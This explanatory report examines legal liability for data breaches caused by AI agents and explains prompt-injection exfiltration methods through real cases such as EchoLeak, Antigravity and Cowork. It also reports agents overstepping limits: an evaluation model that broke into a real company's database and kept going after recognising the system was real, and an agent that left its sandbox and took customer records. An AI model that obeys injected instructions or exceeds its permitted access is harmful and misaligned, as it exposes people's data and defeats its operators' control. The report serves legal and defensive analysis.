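# Liability and enforcement for data breaches caused by AI agent features

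## How AI agents leak data and who is involved

Data breach law determines who pays when private information reaches someone who should not have it. Legislatures, regulators and courts developed most of it around familiar incidents, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. AI agents have added another kind of breach. An AI agent is software built on a language model that reads data and takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or opening web addresses. Someone who can put text in front of an agent can sometimes get it to send out private data without breaking into any computer. The companies that sell agents often classify such leaks as problems their security programmes will not fix. The rules on whether the seller must cover the resulting losses, or whether they stay with its customers and the people whose data leaked, differ between the United States, the European Union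 and the United Kingdom.

The law does not yet define an agent, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), roughly defines one as a system that joins a language model to other tools and can probably plan, reason, act and learn. Conventional software follows steps that its programmers wrote, in a predictable order, whereas an agent receives a goal and generates the steps itself. It may therefore use methods that neither its developer nor its operator expected. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) starts its advice to companies from this possibility.

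### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Before each step, the agent's software combines the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as emails or web pages, into a single sequence. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "eventually gets glued together". In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV for interview, and the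 system may do so.

Databases once had a similar fault. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending visitors' input through a separate channel, where the database engine cannot execute it. Language models have no such channel, and David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely. Vendors mark outside text with labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

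Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the observation into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the vendor or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal detector has to work out from the numbers which of the two it was, with even odds beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

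$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred times. For the initial numbers some overlap is certain, because instructions and documents share a vocabulary. For the later stages, where context has changed the numbers, the proof assumes it.

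The theorem covers only defences that work inside the model, not systems in which separate software decides whether a message may leave. This matters for liability because a vendor may be able to stop the leak even if it cannot stop every injection.

The success rate of prompt injections varies a good deal by model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 per cent (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even the lower rate is one success in 200 attempts, which is poor protection when an attempt may take no more than an email.

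### The three conditions for a leak

An injected instruction does little harm on its own. Willison's article lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out.

The first is usually the reason for having an agent. An email inbox meets the second, since anyone can write to it. An agent that cannot send email may still meet the third by loading an image or displaying a link whose web address contains stolen text. Removing any one of the three defeats the attack, and vendors who fixed past leaks mostly did so by removing the third.

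Customers can recreate these conditions, however, for example by connecting one supplier's agent to a second supplier's email tool and a third's database, each harmless alone. Willison thinks vendors can do nothing to protect users who mix tools this way. That is probably too strong for a vendor that sells all the parts as one product, but such mixing is a real problem for any rule that puts the whole loss on the vendor.

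### An injected instruction: EchoLeak

The best-documented injection against a widely sold product is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal files. Its answer contained a web address with private data inside, which the employee's software opened automatically, without a click. Microsoft had several safeguards in place, including a filter for injected instructions and a list of permitted web domains, but the attack got past all of them.

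Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak is good evidence that data can be leaked this way, but because Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, it doesn't show how courts would treat actual victims.

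Willison keeps a list of similar leaks, with entries from January, May and July 2026 that involve products from Microsoft, Anthropic and the email company Superhuman. Most are demonstrations by researchers, perhaps partly because real attacks are hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, in which the data leaked from the vendor's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could miss it. A customer in that position may depend on the vendor to learn of the breach.

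### A fault with no attacker: Meta's internal agent

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, an employee followed it, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal documents. Meta gave it the company's second-highest severity rating.

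The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The spokesperson also stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have checked it first. A vendor facing a claim would likewise argue that a human decision came between the software and the harm. This argument has some force when an agent gives advice, but much less when the agent sends the data itself.

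On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault in Copilot Chat that involved no such decision. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the assistant summarised emails labelled confidential, despite rules that customers had set up to block its access. Microsoft began releasing a fix in February. Exposing emails to the assistant is a smaller harm than delivering them to a stranger, but it happened even though these customers had used the precaution that the product offered.

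### An agent that exceeds its task: the mistaken security exercise

An agent can also cause a breach at a company that never installed it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking ability by giving them a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such test that went wrong. The written instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Anthropic ran that environment with an outside firm, Irregular. The fictional company also shared its name with a real website.

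In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it instead. It extracted credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of "production data" (data from live systems). Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls this live customer data, but Anthropic's account does not identify whose data it was. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

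Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes the incidents to the misconfigured environment, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. One could also point to the model, which carried on, or to the victims, whose defences were breached with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent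 would do the same.

Similar reports followed. In October, India's cybersecurity agency warned that agents had reached confidential corporate data undetected, as Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (2026). In November, WorkOS, which makes infrastructure for software developers, said that an agent had taken customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A researcher who contacted the company explained that the agent had been running a security benchmark and had left its test environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). WorkOS noticed the unusual volume of queries the same day and cut off public access to the tool.

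Neither this route nor the faults at Meta and Microsoft require all three of Willison's conditions, so a vendor that blocked every way for an attacker to extract data would still face both risks.

### Who could pay, and on what basis

The model developer trains the language model that an agent runs on. The vendor sells the product containing the agent feature, and is sometimes also the model developer. The deployer is the organisation that switches the feature on and gives it access to data. The affected people are those whose personal data leaked. They often have no contract with the vendor and may never have heard of it. With EchoLeak, only Microsoft could repair the product, but the exposed data belonged to its customers and to the people who appeared in their files. Much of the argument about liability arises because the party able to fix a fault is different from the parties harmed by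 it.

The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also acknowledges that agents make it harder to identify the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Alston & Bird describe a recent California law under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot escape liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

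Under negligence, a company pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. A regulatory fine punishes a company for breaking a rule and goes to the state, so the people affected usually receive none of it. They can get compensation, but they generally have to claim it and show what harm they suffered.

Liability in negligence, and under a good deal of regulation, depends on whether security was reasonable. Reasonable security is the level of protection the law expects, given the risk, the available precautions and their cost. Foreseeable risks weigh more heavily in that judgment, and it is getting hard to call this risk unforeseeable. David C warned of it in December 2025. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on the careful adoption of agents jointly with the US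 National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### The payroll example

The payroll example is an invented case, simple enough to analyze under each body of law in turn. A payroll firm switches on a software vendor's AI assistant, which can read payroll records, open documents from outside and send data over the internet. An attacker plants a poisoned document, one with hidden instructions, among the files the assistant reads. The assistant follows the instructions and sends the attacker the names and social security or national identity numbers of 50,000 employees. Of these employees, 10,000 are in California and 5,000 are in the EU.

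Six months earlier, the vendor had received a report of the same weakness and closed it as out of scope. Vendors use that label for weaknesses they do not accept as security vulnerabilities, do not reward or do not commit to fixing.

In this example, the payroll firm is the deployer. It chose to connect the assistant to its most sensitive records, but it could not rewrite the product and may not have known about the report. The vendor knew about the report and could have changed the design. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after Aim Security reported it, which suggests that six months would have been enough for at least a partial repair. The closed report is the most damaging fact for the vendor because it establishes when the vendor knew. The vendor's best reply is probably that its competitors close the same kind of report for the same reasons.

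## What vendors refuse to treat as a vulnerability, and what they could fix

That reply is only partly true, because vendors treat such reports quite differently. Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers where to report a weakness and which kinds the company wants to hear about. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. The easiest way to see what the industry regards as a security flaw in an AI product is to read these rules.

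### What the written policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website. They found no policy, bounty or contact address for reporting a weakness for 96 vendors (36 per cent). About 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks in their rules.

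The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups. They classed 46 (17 per cent) as proactive because these companies explained how to report AI weaknesses, though eight of them offered only a side channel that paid nothing. Another 115 (44 per cent) were silent, with rules that did not address AI. The researchers called the remaining 103 (39 per cent) restrictive, but only seven of these refused AI reports outright. The other 96 had no channel for reports of any kind, and many of them may be young firms that have not yet set one up. Silent vendors do not necessarily refuse to fix AI flaws either, since the code editor company Cursor patched prompt injection flaws even though its rules did not mention AI.

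Vendors whose policies did address AI often accepted reports of prompt injection. They accepted it 10 of the 14 times it came up, or 71 per cent. They accepted jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its own content rules, three of 11 times (27 per cent). With numbers this small, one vendor changing its mind would move the prompt injection rate by seven points. Still, the gap makes sense. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, whereas an injection can harm somebody else. The 71 per cent rate makes it harder for the vendor in the payroll example to argue, as it would like to, that everybody closes such reports.

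The wording of a policy also seems to matter. Vendors accepted unauthorised access to data as a vulnerability all nine times it came up. An injection that leaks payroll records is a form of unauthorised access, so a vendor might accept or reject the same incident depending on whether the researcher leads with the result or the method. Piao and colleagues describe one view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever technique produced it. A court considering 50,000 leaked records would probably take the same view.

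The study also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI weaknesses. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced consistently, and four called the risk low. Only two said they could not patch it, making the strongest excuse the least used. These counts cover all AI weaknesses, so they are at best a rough guide to injection.

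### Bounty rules since the study

The study covers policies up to August 2025, and the largest companies have since widened what they pay for. OpenAI's rules in the study described model security issues as poorly suited to a bounty because they were not separate flaws that it could fix directly. In March 2026, it started a second bounty that covers injections that hijack a user's agent and leak sensitive data, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The threshold screens out flukes, but it also excludes some attacks that ought to worry a customer. If an injection works one time in three, an attacker who can send ten emails will probably succeed at least once.

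Google opened a bounty program for AI products in October 2025. One qualifying example, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is a prompt injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of flaws that leak sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek. But its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude payment for issues the company already knows about.

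In its published severity table for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection that takes another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to click on anything, and as Important if the victim does. However, Microsoft warns in its Copilot bounty rules that it typically does not pay for categories of weakness for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This is understandable, because another example of a known problem adds little information, but it gives outsiders the least reason to study the most general weaknesses.

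### How vendors decline a report

Vendors' rules on what counts as a vulnerability leave room for judgement, and their replies to individual reports vary a good deal. Many of the known cases come from security firms that sell protection against these attacks and so have an interest in making vendors look careless. Some of these firms publish the vendors' replies in full, which makes their accounts easier to check.

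Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes an attack in which Copilot Chat reads an online article controlled by the attacker, then leaks a secret key from the developer's files through the web address of an image, much as in EchoLeak. Checkmarx reported this on 15 October 2025. Microsoft replied that the behaviour did not count as a security vulnerability and closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It said that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. Checkmarx says no click is needed once the assistant has read the article. If that is right, the leak would seem to be Critical under Microsoft's own severity table, so the two companies disagree less about the standard than about how much the victim has to do.

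Vendors also answer that the product works as designed. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents. A researcher who posts as P1njc70r soon reported that it leaked data through images in much the same way, and said that Google had flagged the report as "intended behavior". Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records the exchange. Google certainly intended the editor to display images, but it presumably did not intend the editor to send passwords to strangers.

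Within days Google was instead calling data exfiltration a "known issue". It added the problem to a public list of issues that don't qualify for rewards and said it was working on fixes. Some of these flaws were older than Antigravity, which grew out of Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed from another company in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* is by a researcher who had reported the same leaks to Windsurf in May 2025. "Known issue" is more candid than "intended behavior", but it can discourage further reports. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* explains that the firm never reported its own version of the attack because Google had indicated that it already knew of the risk. The label also has a drawback for vendors, because publishing a list of known leaks makes it hard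 to deny knowledge of them later.

Anthropic left users to guard against a known flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that can read files on the user's computer. Two days after Anthropic released a preview in January 2026, PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork upload those files to an attacker's account. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces the flaw to an earlier Claude product in October 2025. Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it, and advised users to avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because Cowork is meant to work with the user's files.

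Cursor responded similarly in August 2025, after the firm Zenity showed that a customer's support ticket could make the agent in Cursor's code editor leak a developer's credentials. Cursor called this a known issue and recommended that users connect only to sources of trusted content. Willison thinks this is "pretty difficult" because hostile text can arrive by many routes.

Google gave two inconsistent reasons for rejecting a report about its Gemini assistant. Gemini refuses to load external images, which blocks the attack that worked on Copilot Chat, but it does display links, so the same technique still works if the user clicks on one. Checkmarx reported this on 5 October 2025. Four days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but wrote in its letter that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. A court would want to know whether Google could not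 fix the problem or had decided it wasn't worth fixing. According to the letter, the product team has to follow monitoring and escalation procedures only if Google accepts a report as a security vulnerability.

Sometimes the vendor gives no decision. On 23 May 2026 PromptArmor told Atlassian that Rovo, the agent in Atlassian's workplace software, could be made to send internal tickets and documents to an outside website. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number two days later. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, Atlassian then left follow-up messages in June and July unanswered, and Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August, when PromptArmor went public. The attack worked even where an organisation had switched off web search, because that setting did not remove the agent's tool for opening web addresses. This account is PromptArmor's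 alone. But Piao and colleagues had placed Atlassian among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports, so a good written policy apparently does not guarantee an answer.

A vendor can also accept a report and pay for it without telling its customers about the flaw. The researcher Aonan Guan planted instructions in titles and comments on the software platform GitHub, where agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub read them and leaked access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that GitHub first dismissed the finding as a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Anthropic rated the severity at 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, and Google also paid.

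As of April, none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the catalogue number that security scanners use to recognise a known flaw, though Anthropic did add to the security notes in its documentation. A customer on an older version was unlikely to learn of the danger, which weakens any later argument that the customer should have protected itself.

### What vendors later fixed

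Some vendors did change their products. Anthropic responded to the Cowork demonstration by updating the virtual machine, the sealed-off environment where the agent runs, to restrict its access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce fixed a leak in its Agentforce product that Noma Security made public in September 2025. Instructions typed into a web form for sales enquiries could make the agent send out customers' email addresses. Salesforce corrected its list of approved image sources, then added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops the agent from generating links to sites not on an approved list.

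Other repairs were slow. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of Copilot flaws that the security firm Varonis reported in December 2025. Microsoft did not address them until mid-August 2026, taking about twice as long as it had with EchoLeak.

By April 2026 Google had patched a separate flaw in Antigravity that let attackers run their own code on a developer's machine, CyberScoop reported. But in June, Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, still extracted a key through an image, about seven months after Google had listed exfiltration as a known issue. Google may have prioritized the code-execution flaw because it gave attackers control of the whole machine. That would be defensible, but it doesn't explain why exfiltration was still possible seven months later.

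The Cowork and Salesforce repairs both restricted what the agent could reach or where it could send data, and neither depended on teaching a model to distinguish instructions from documents.

### The vendors' case for layered defences

The vendors' best argument is that nobody knows how to eliminate injection, for the reasons David C and Pant and colleagues give. Even Odson and Morris, who broke Antigravity's protections, write that there is "no single line of code to patch". If a developer trains a model to resist one phrasing, an attacker can use another. Vendors therefore combine partial defences, such as training the model to resist injection, filtering incoming text, and having a second program audit what the agent is about to do.

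These layers do help. VentureBeat compared what four leading developers had published on injection by the end of May 2026, and Anthropic's figures were the most detailed. Professional attackers tried to hijack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten times in each of 129 web environments. An automated attacker that adapted to the model's responses also tried to hijack it in a coding environment. Meta tested LlamaFirewall, its package of filters, on a public set of 97 tasks.

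| System under attack | Successful hijacks without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, browsing | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Agent tasks with LlamaFirewall | 17.6% | 1.75% | 90% |

A hijack means the agent obeyed the attacker, whether or not any data leaked. The three rows can't be compared with one another because the attackers and tasks differed. OpenAI published a single score for resistance to attacks it already knew about, and Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between two versions (higher is better), and Opus 4.8 did worse on coding tasks than the model before it.

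A vendor could fairly say that a 98 per cent reduction is reasonable security. Willison would disagree, having written that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker keeps trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops a trick once will often stop it again, so the true figure could be well below that. Even so, repeated attempts make the risk higher than the rate per attempt suggests.

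VentureBeat points out that the 0.5 per cent figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, which have built-in safeguards. A company that builds on the model through Anthropic's API does not get those safeguards and has to add its own. If the vendor in the payroll example had built its assistant that way, the model developer's published figure would be very weak evidence of the assistant's safety.

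The published comparison has no figure for how many legitimate tasks the safeguards blocked, and only one result hints at how they affect usefulness. Successful browser hijacks fell to zero with safeguards on and the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. But that reasoning is meant to help with harder tasks, and customers who want an agent for those tasks may not accept losing it.

### Defences outside the model

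Willison's alternative is to cut off the agent's ability to send data out, which he generally finds the easiest of his three conditions to remove. Ordinary software between the agent and the internet can do this by blocking any site that isn't on an approved list, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. Anthropic uses a variant in the web-fetching tool it offers to programmers. The tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, never ones Claude composed, so an attacker cannot use it to send out a secret by having Claude write the secret into a new address. Willison notes that some applications leave a gap by pasting strangers' text into the conversation, along with any addresses it contains.

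An approved list fails to protect data if an attacker can collect the data through any site on it. Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can set up a page and log the requests it receives. Salesforce's included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Cowork's included Anthropic's own servers, and the attack uploaded the victim's files there under the attacker's account (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Each company had chosen the right kind of defence but left a gap in it. A vendor can close such a gap by correcting the list, but it cannot correct a language model in the same way.

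Restricting an AI assistant to a short list of familiar addresses limits some products more than others. A research assistant would do its job poorly under this restriction because it needs to open unfamiliar sites. A payroll assistant needs to reach banks, tax authorities and perhaps a pension provider, so the restriction would barely affect it.

Asking the user to confirm before any data leaves is easier to build but also easier to defeat. In Odson and Morris's test, Antigravity did ask, but it described the action in harmless terms without showing the command or the destination, and the user agreed. To be useful, the request has to come from software that shows the real destination and data, not from the agent's summary. People also stop reading prompts that appear too often. PromptArmor notes that Antigravity's default settings let the agent decide when to ask, and that its selling point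 is running several agents at once while the user does something else. Confirmation probably works best for rare and serious actions, such as sending 50,000 identity numbers to an unfamiliar website, which most payroll clerks would know to refuse.

Vendors can also design an agent so that the part with access to private data never reads untrusted text. One model, with no tools, reads the outside document and may return only certain kinds of answer, such as a date or a number of hours worked. A second model can use the payroll system but receives only those answers. If the document contains an instruction to send out the records, the instruction is not a permitted answer and does not reach the second model. Such an agent is less flexible, because it cannot respond to anything in a document that its designers did not provide for. Free text, such as an employee's letter disputing a payslip,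 would have to go to a person or to a model with fewer powers. A 2025 paper on design patterns for securing agents against injection, listed by Willison, had eleven authors, including people from Google and Microsoft, so major vendors almost certainly know of the approach.

Limiting an agent's permissions does more to reduce the size of a leak than to prevent one. Willison advises developers to give coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little of value. A payroll assistant could be restricted to opening one employee's record at a time, or to working without identity numbers. It could then no longer answer questions that require the whole file, such as which departments have the most overtime. The agent must also be unable to bypass the limit. In PromptArmor's test of Antigravity, a default setting barred the agent from opening a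 file of credentials with its file reader, so it printed the contents with a terminal command instead.

### A permanent flaw and an avoidable leak

Vendors and researchers often mean different things when they discuss whether a problem can be fixed. Embrace The Red calls the Antigravity repairs "relatively simple bug fixes", while Odson and Morris see no single place to patch. Both can be right, because nobody can promise that Antigravity's model will ignore every hidden instruction, but Google can stop the editor from loading images from unknown websites, as it already does in Gemini. There may be reasons to treat a code editor differently, since developers want to see the pages they are building, but those are reasons of convenience and don't make the fix technically impossible.

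The distinction is easier to see if one splits the risk in two:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{hijack}) \times P(\text{data gets out} \mid \text{hijack})$$

The claim that no complete fix exists applies to the chance that an injection succeeds, which training and filters can lower but not, as far as anyone knows, bring to zero. The harm a successful injection can do depends on ordinary engineering decisions about where the agent can send data, which actions need confirmation and what the agent can access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one injection in 200 succeeds and the agent can send data anywhere, so that one attempt in 200 can end in a leak. If an approved list of destinations stops 98 per cent of hijacked agents from getting data out, the figure falls to one in 10,000, even though the model is just as easy to hijack. If the agent can also read only 500 records at a time, a leak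 exposes perhaps 500 people instead of 50,000.

A test of reasonable security has to include all of these quantities and the cost of each precaution. In the payroll example, the vendor could truthfully say that no one knows how to guarantee that an assistant will never follow instructions in a poisoned document. It would have a much harder time explaining why the assistant could send the whole payroll to an address that nobody at the firm had approved.

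## The Federal Trade Commission's test for unfair and deceptive security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is the US federal agency most likely to demand that explanation. Congress has never passed a general statute on data security, so the FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by almost any kind of business, whatever technology it sells. The agency had brought more than 90 data security actions by February 2026, according to *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026).

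Most of these actions ended in a settlement. The company accepts an order, usually without admitting anything, and no judge decides whether its security broke the law. The FTC's complaints are therefore the best guide to what it expects of companies, but they contain allegations rather than findings. A vendor with enough money to go to court might win on points that earlier companies did not contest.

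### Deception and unfairness

A company deceives consumers if its claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable people about a fact that matters to their choice. In a security case, the FTC compares what the company promised with what it did. It does not have to show that anyone lost money or that the company meant to mislead. If a vendor advertises that its assistant never sends data to outsiders, a single prompt injection that leaks data disproves the claim. A vendor that promises only "reasonable" security is safer, because the FTC has to prove that the security was unreasonable.

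A practice can be unfair even if the vendor made no promise about it. Under a definition Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC must establish all three elements, so its claim fails if the vendor rebuts any one of them.

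Freeman and Bowling, who advise companies on privacy law, write that Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness more sparingly than deception. In May 2026, only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans. Both commissioners nonetheless voted for an unfairness charge in the Illuminate Education case, described below, so a vendor that promised little could still face one.

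### What the Wyndham and LabMD rulings settled

Two appeals courts have examined how far the FTC can use its unfairness authority against poor security. *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) involved a hotel group. Hackers had broken into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Wyndham stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords.

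Wyndham argued that Congress had never given the FTC power over cybersecurity, that the agency had never told companies what standard to meet, and that Wyndham was itself the victim of a crime. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected all three arguments. A company can be responsible for harm that criminals inflict if the harm was foreseeable. The FTC does not have to publish detailed rules first either, because the Act itself tells companies to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security. One can write that comparison as

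$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution (including any loss of usefulness), $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of a breach without it and with it, and $L$ is the harm to consumers who could not avoid it. If the inequality holds, leaving out the precaution is hard to defend. The court listed the factors without writing a formula, and it did not expect anyone to calculate them exactly. It accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that companies are not entitled to a rule so precise that it removes every close call.

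The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, because Wyndham had appealed at an early stage. The company settled in December 2015. An AI vendor could still argue that its case is borderline, since the industry has not agreed on a standard defence against injection. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had already received a report of the flaw, just as the Third Circuit thought Wyndham had less excuse after the first break-ins.

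The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file containing the details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. A judge asked to punish a violation would have had no definite standard for assessing LabMD's conduct.

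The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, so it did not decide that question or how much harm the FTC must show. The agency's own administrative judge had dismissed the case because nobody had proved that any patient suffered. The commissioners had overruled him, reasoning that exposing medical information is itself an injury. A vendor whose agent could have leaked data, but apparently never did, would therefore have a serious argument that the FTC had not shown enough harm. That argument would not help the vendor in the payroll example, because an attacker has the identity numbers.

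Since LabMD, the FTC has written more specific requirements into its orders. Such requirements could help address agent flaws, because an order to restrict which sites an assistant can send data to is much easier to enforce than an order to be secure.

### HTC and the borrowed microphone

The FTC's 2013 case against the phone maker HTC is the closest precedent for a leaking agent. HTC's phones ran Google's Android system, which protected functions such as the microphone, and data such as text messages, by making each third-party app declare what it wanted to use. Users had to accept these permissions before installing the app. HTC added its own apps, which users could not remove, and several of them carried out requests from other apps without checking those apps' permissions.

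The main example in the FTC's *In the Matter of HTC America Inc* is HTC's voice recorder, which an app without microphone permission could use to turn on the microphone. The FTC called this kind of flaw permission re-delegation and counted about 18.3 million phones with it. Another HTC app could install software from any server without showing the user a permission screen. A diagnostic tool on about 12.5 million phones exposed text messages and locations to any app that could connect to the internet.

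The FTC alleged that HTC had failed to test its products, train its engineers adequately or follow well-known programming practices. HTC also had no process for receiving and handling vulnerability reports from outside researchers, which delayed its repairs. In *Device Squad*, a summary for businesses, the FTC wrote that HTC "didn't even respond when warned about flaws in its devices".

The unfairness charge followed the three parts of the test. The injury was the risk of fraud, stalking and secret recording. Consumers could not avoid it because they had little or no reason to know about the flaws. HTC could have removed the danger at little cost, for example by adding "a few lines of permission check code". The FTC also brought two deception charges. HTC's manuals told users they would be notified before an app gained access to their information, and an error-reporting tool sometimes sent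 users' locations to HTC even when they had left the relevant box unticked.

The FTC did not identify anyone whose data criminals had stolen through these flaws. It relied on the words "likely to cause" and pointed out that malware developers were already targeting this kind of data. HTC settled, so no court ruled on the argument. After LabMD, a company would have more reason to contest it.

An agent hijacked by a document behaves much like HTC's voice recorder. The document's author has no permission to read payroll records, but the agent does, and it uses that permission on the author's behalf. Programmers call such a program a confused deputy. In both cases, the maker gave its software broad access without making sure the software used it only for people entitled to ask.

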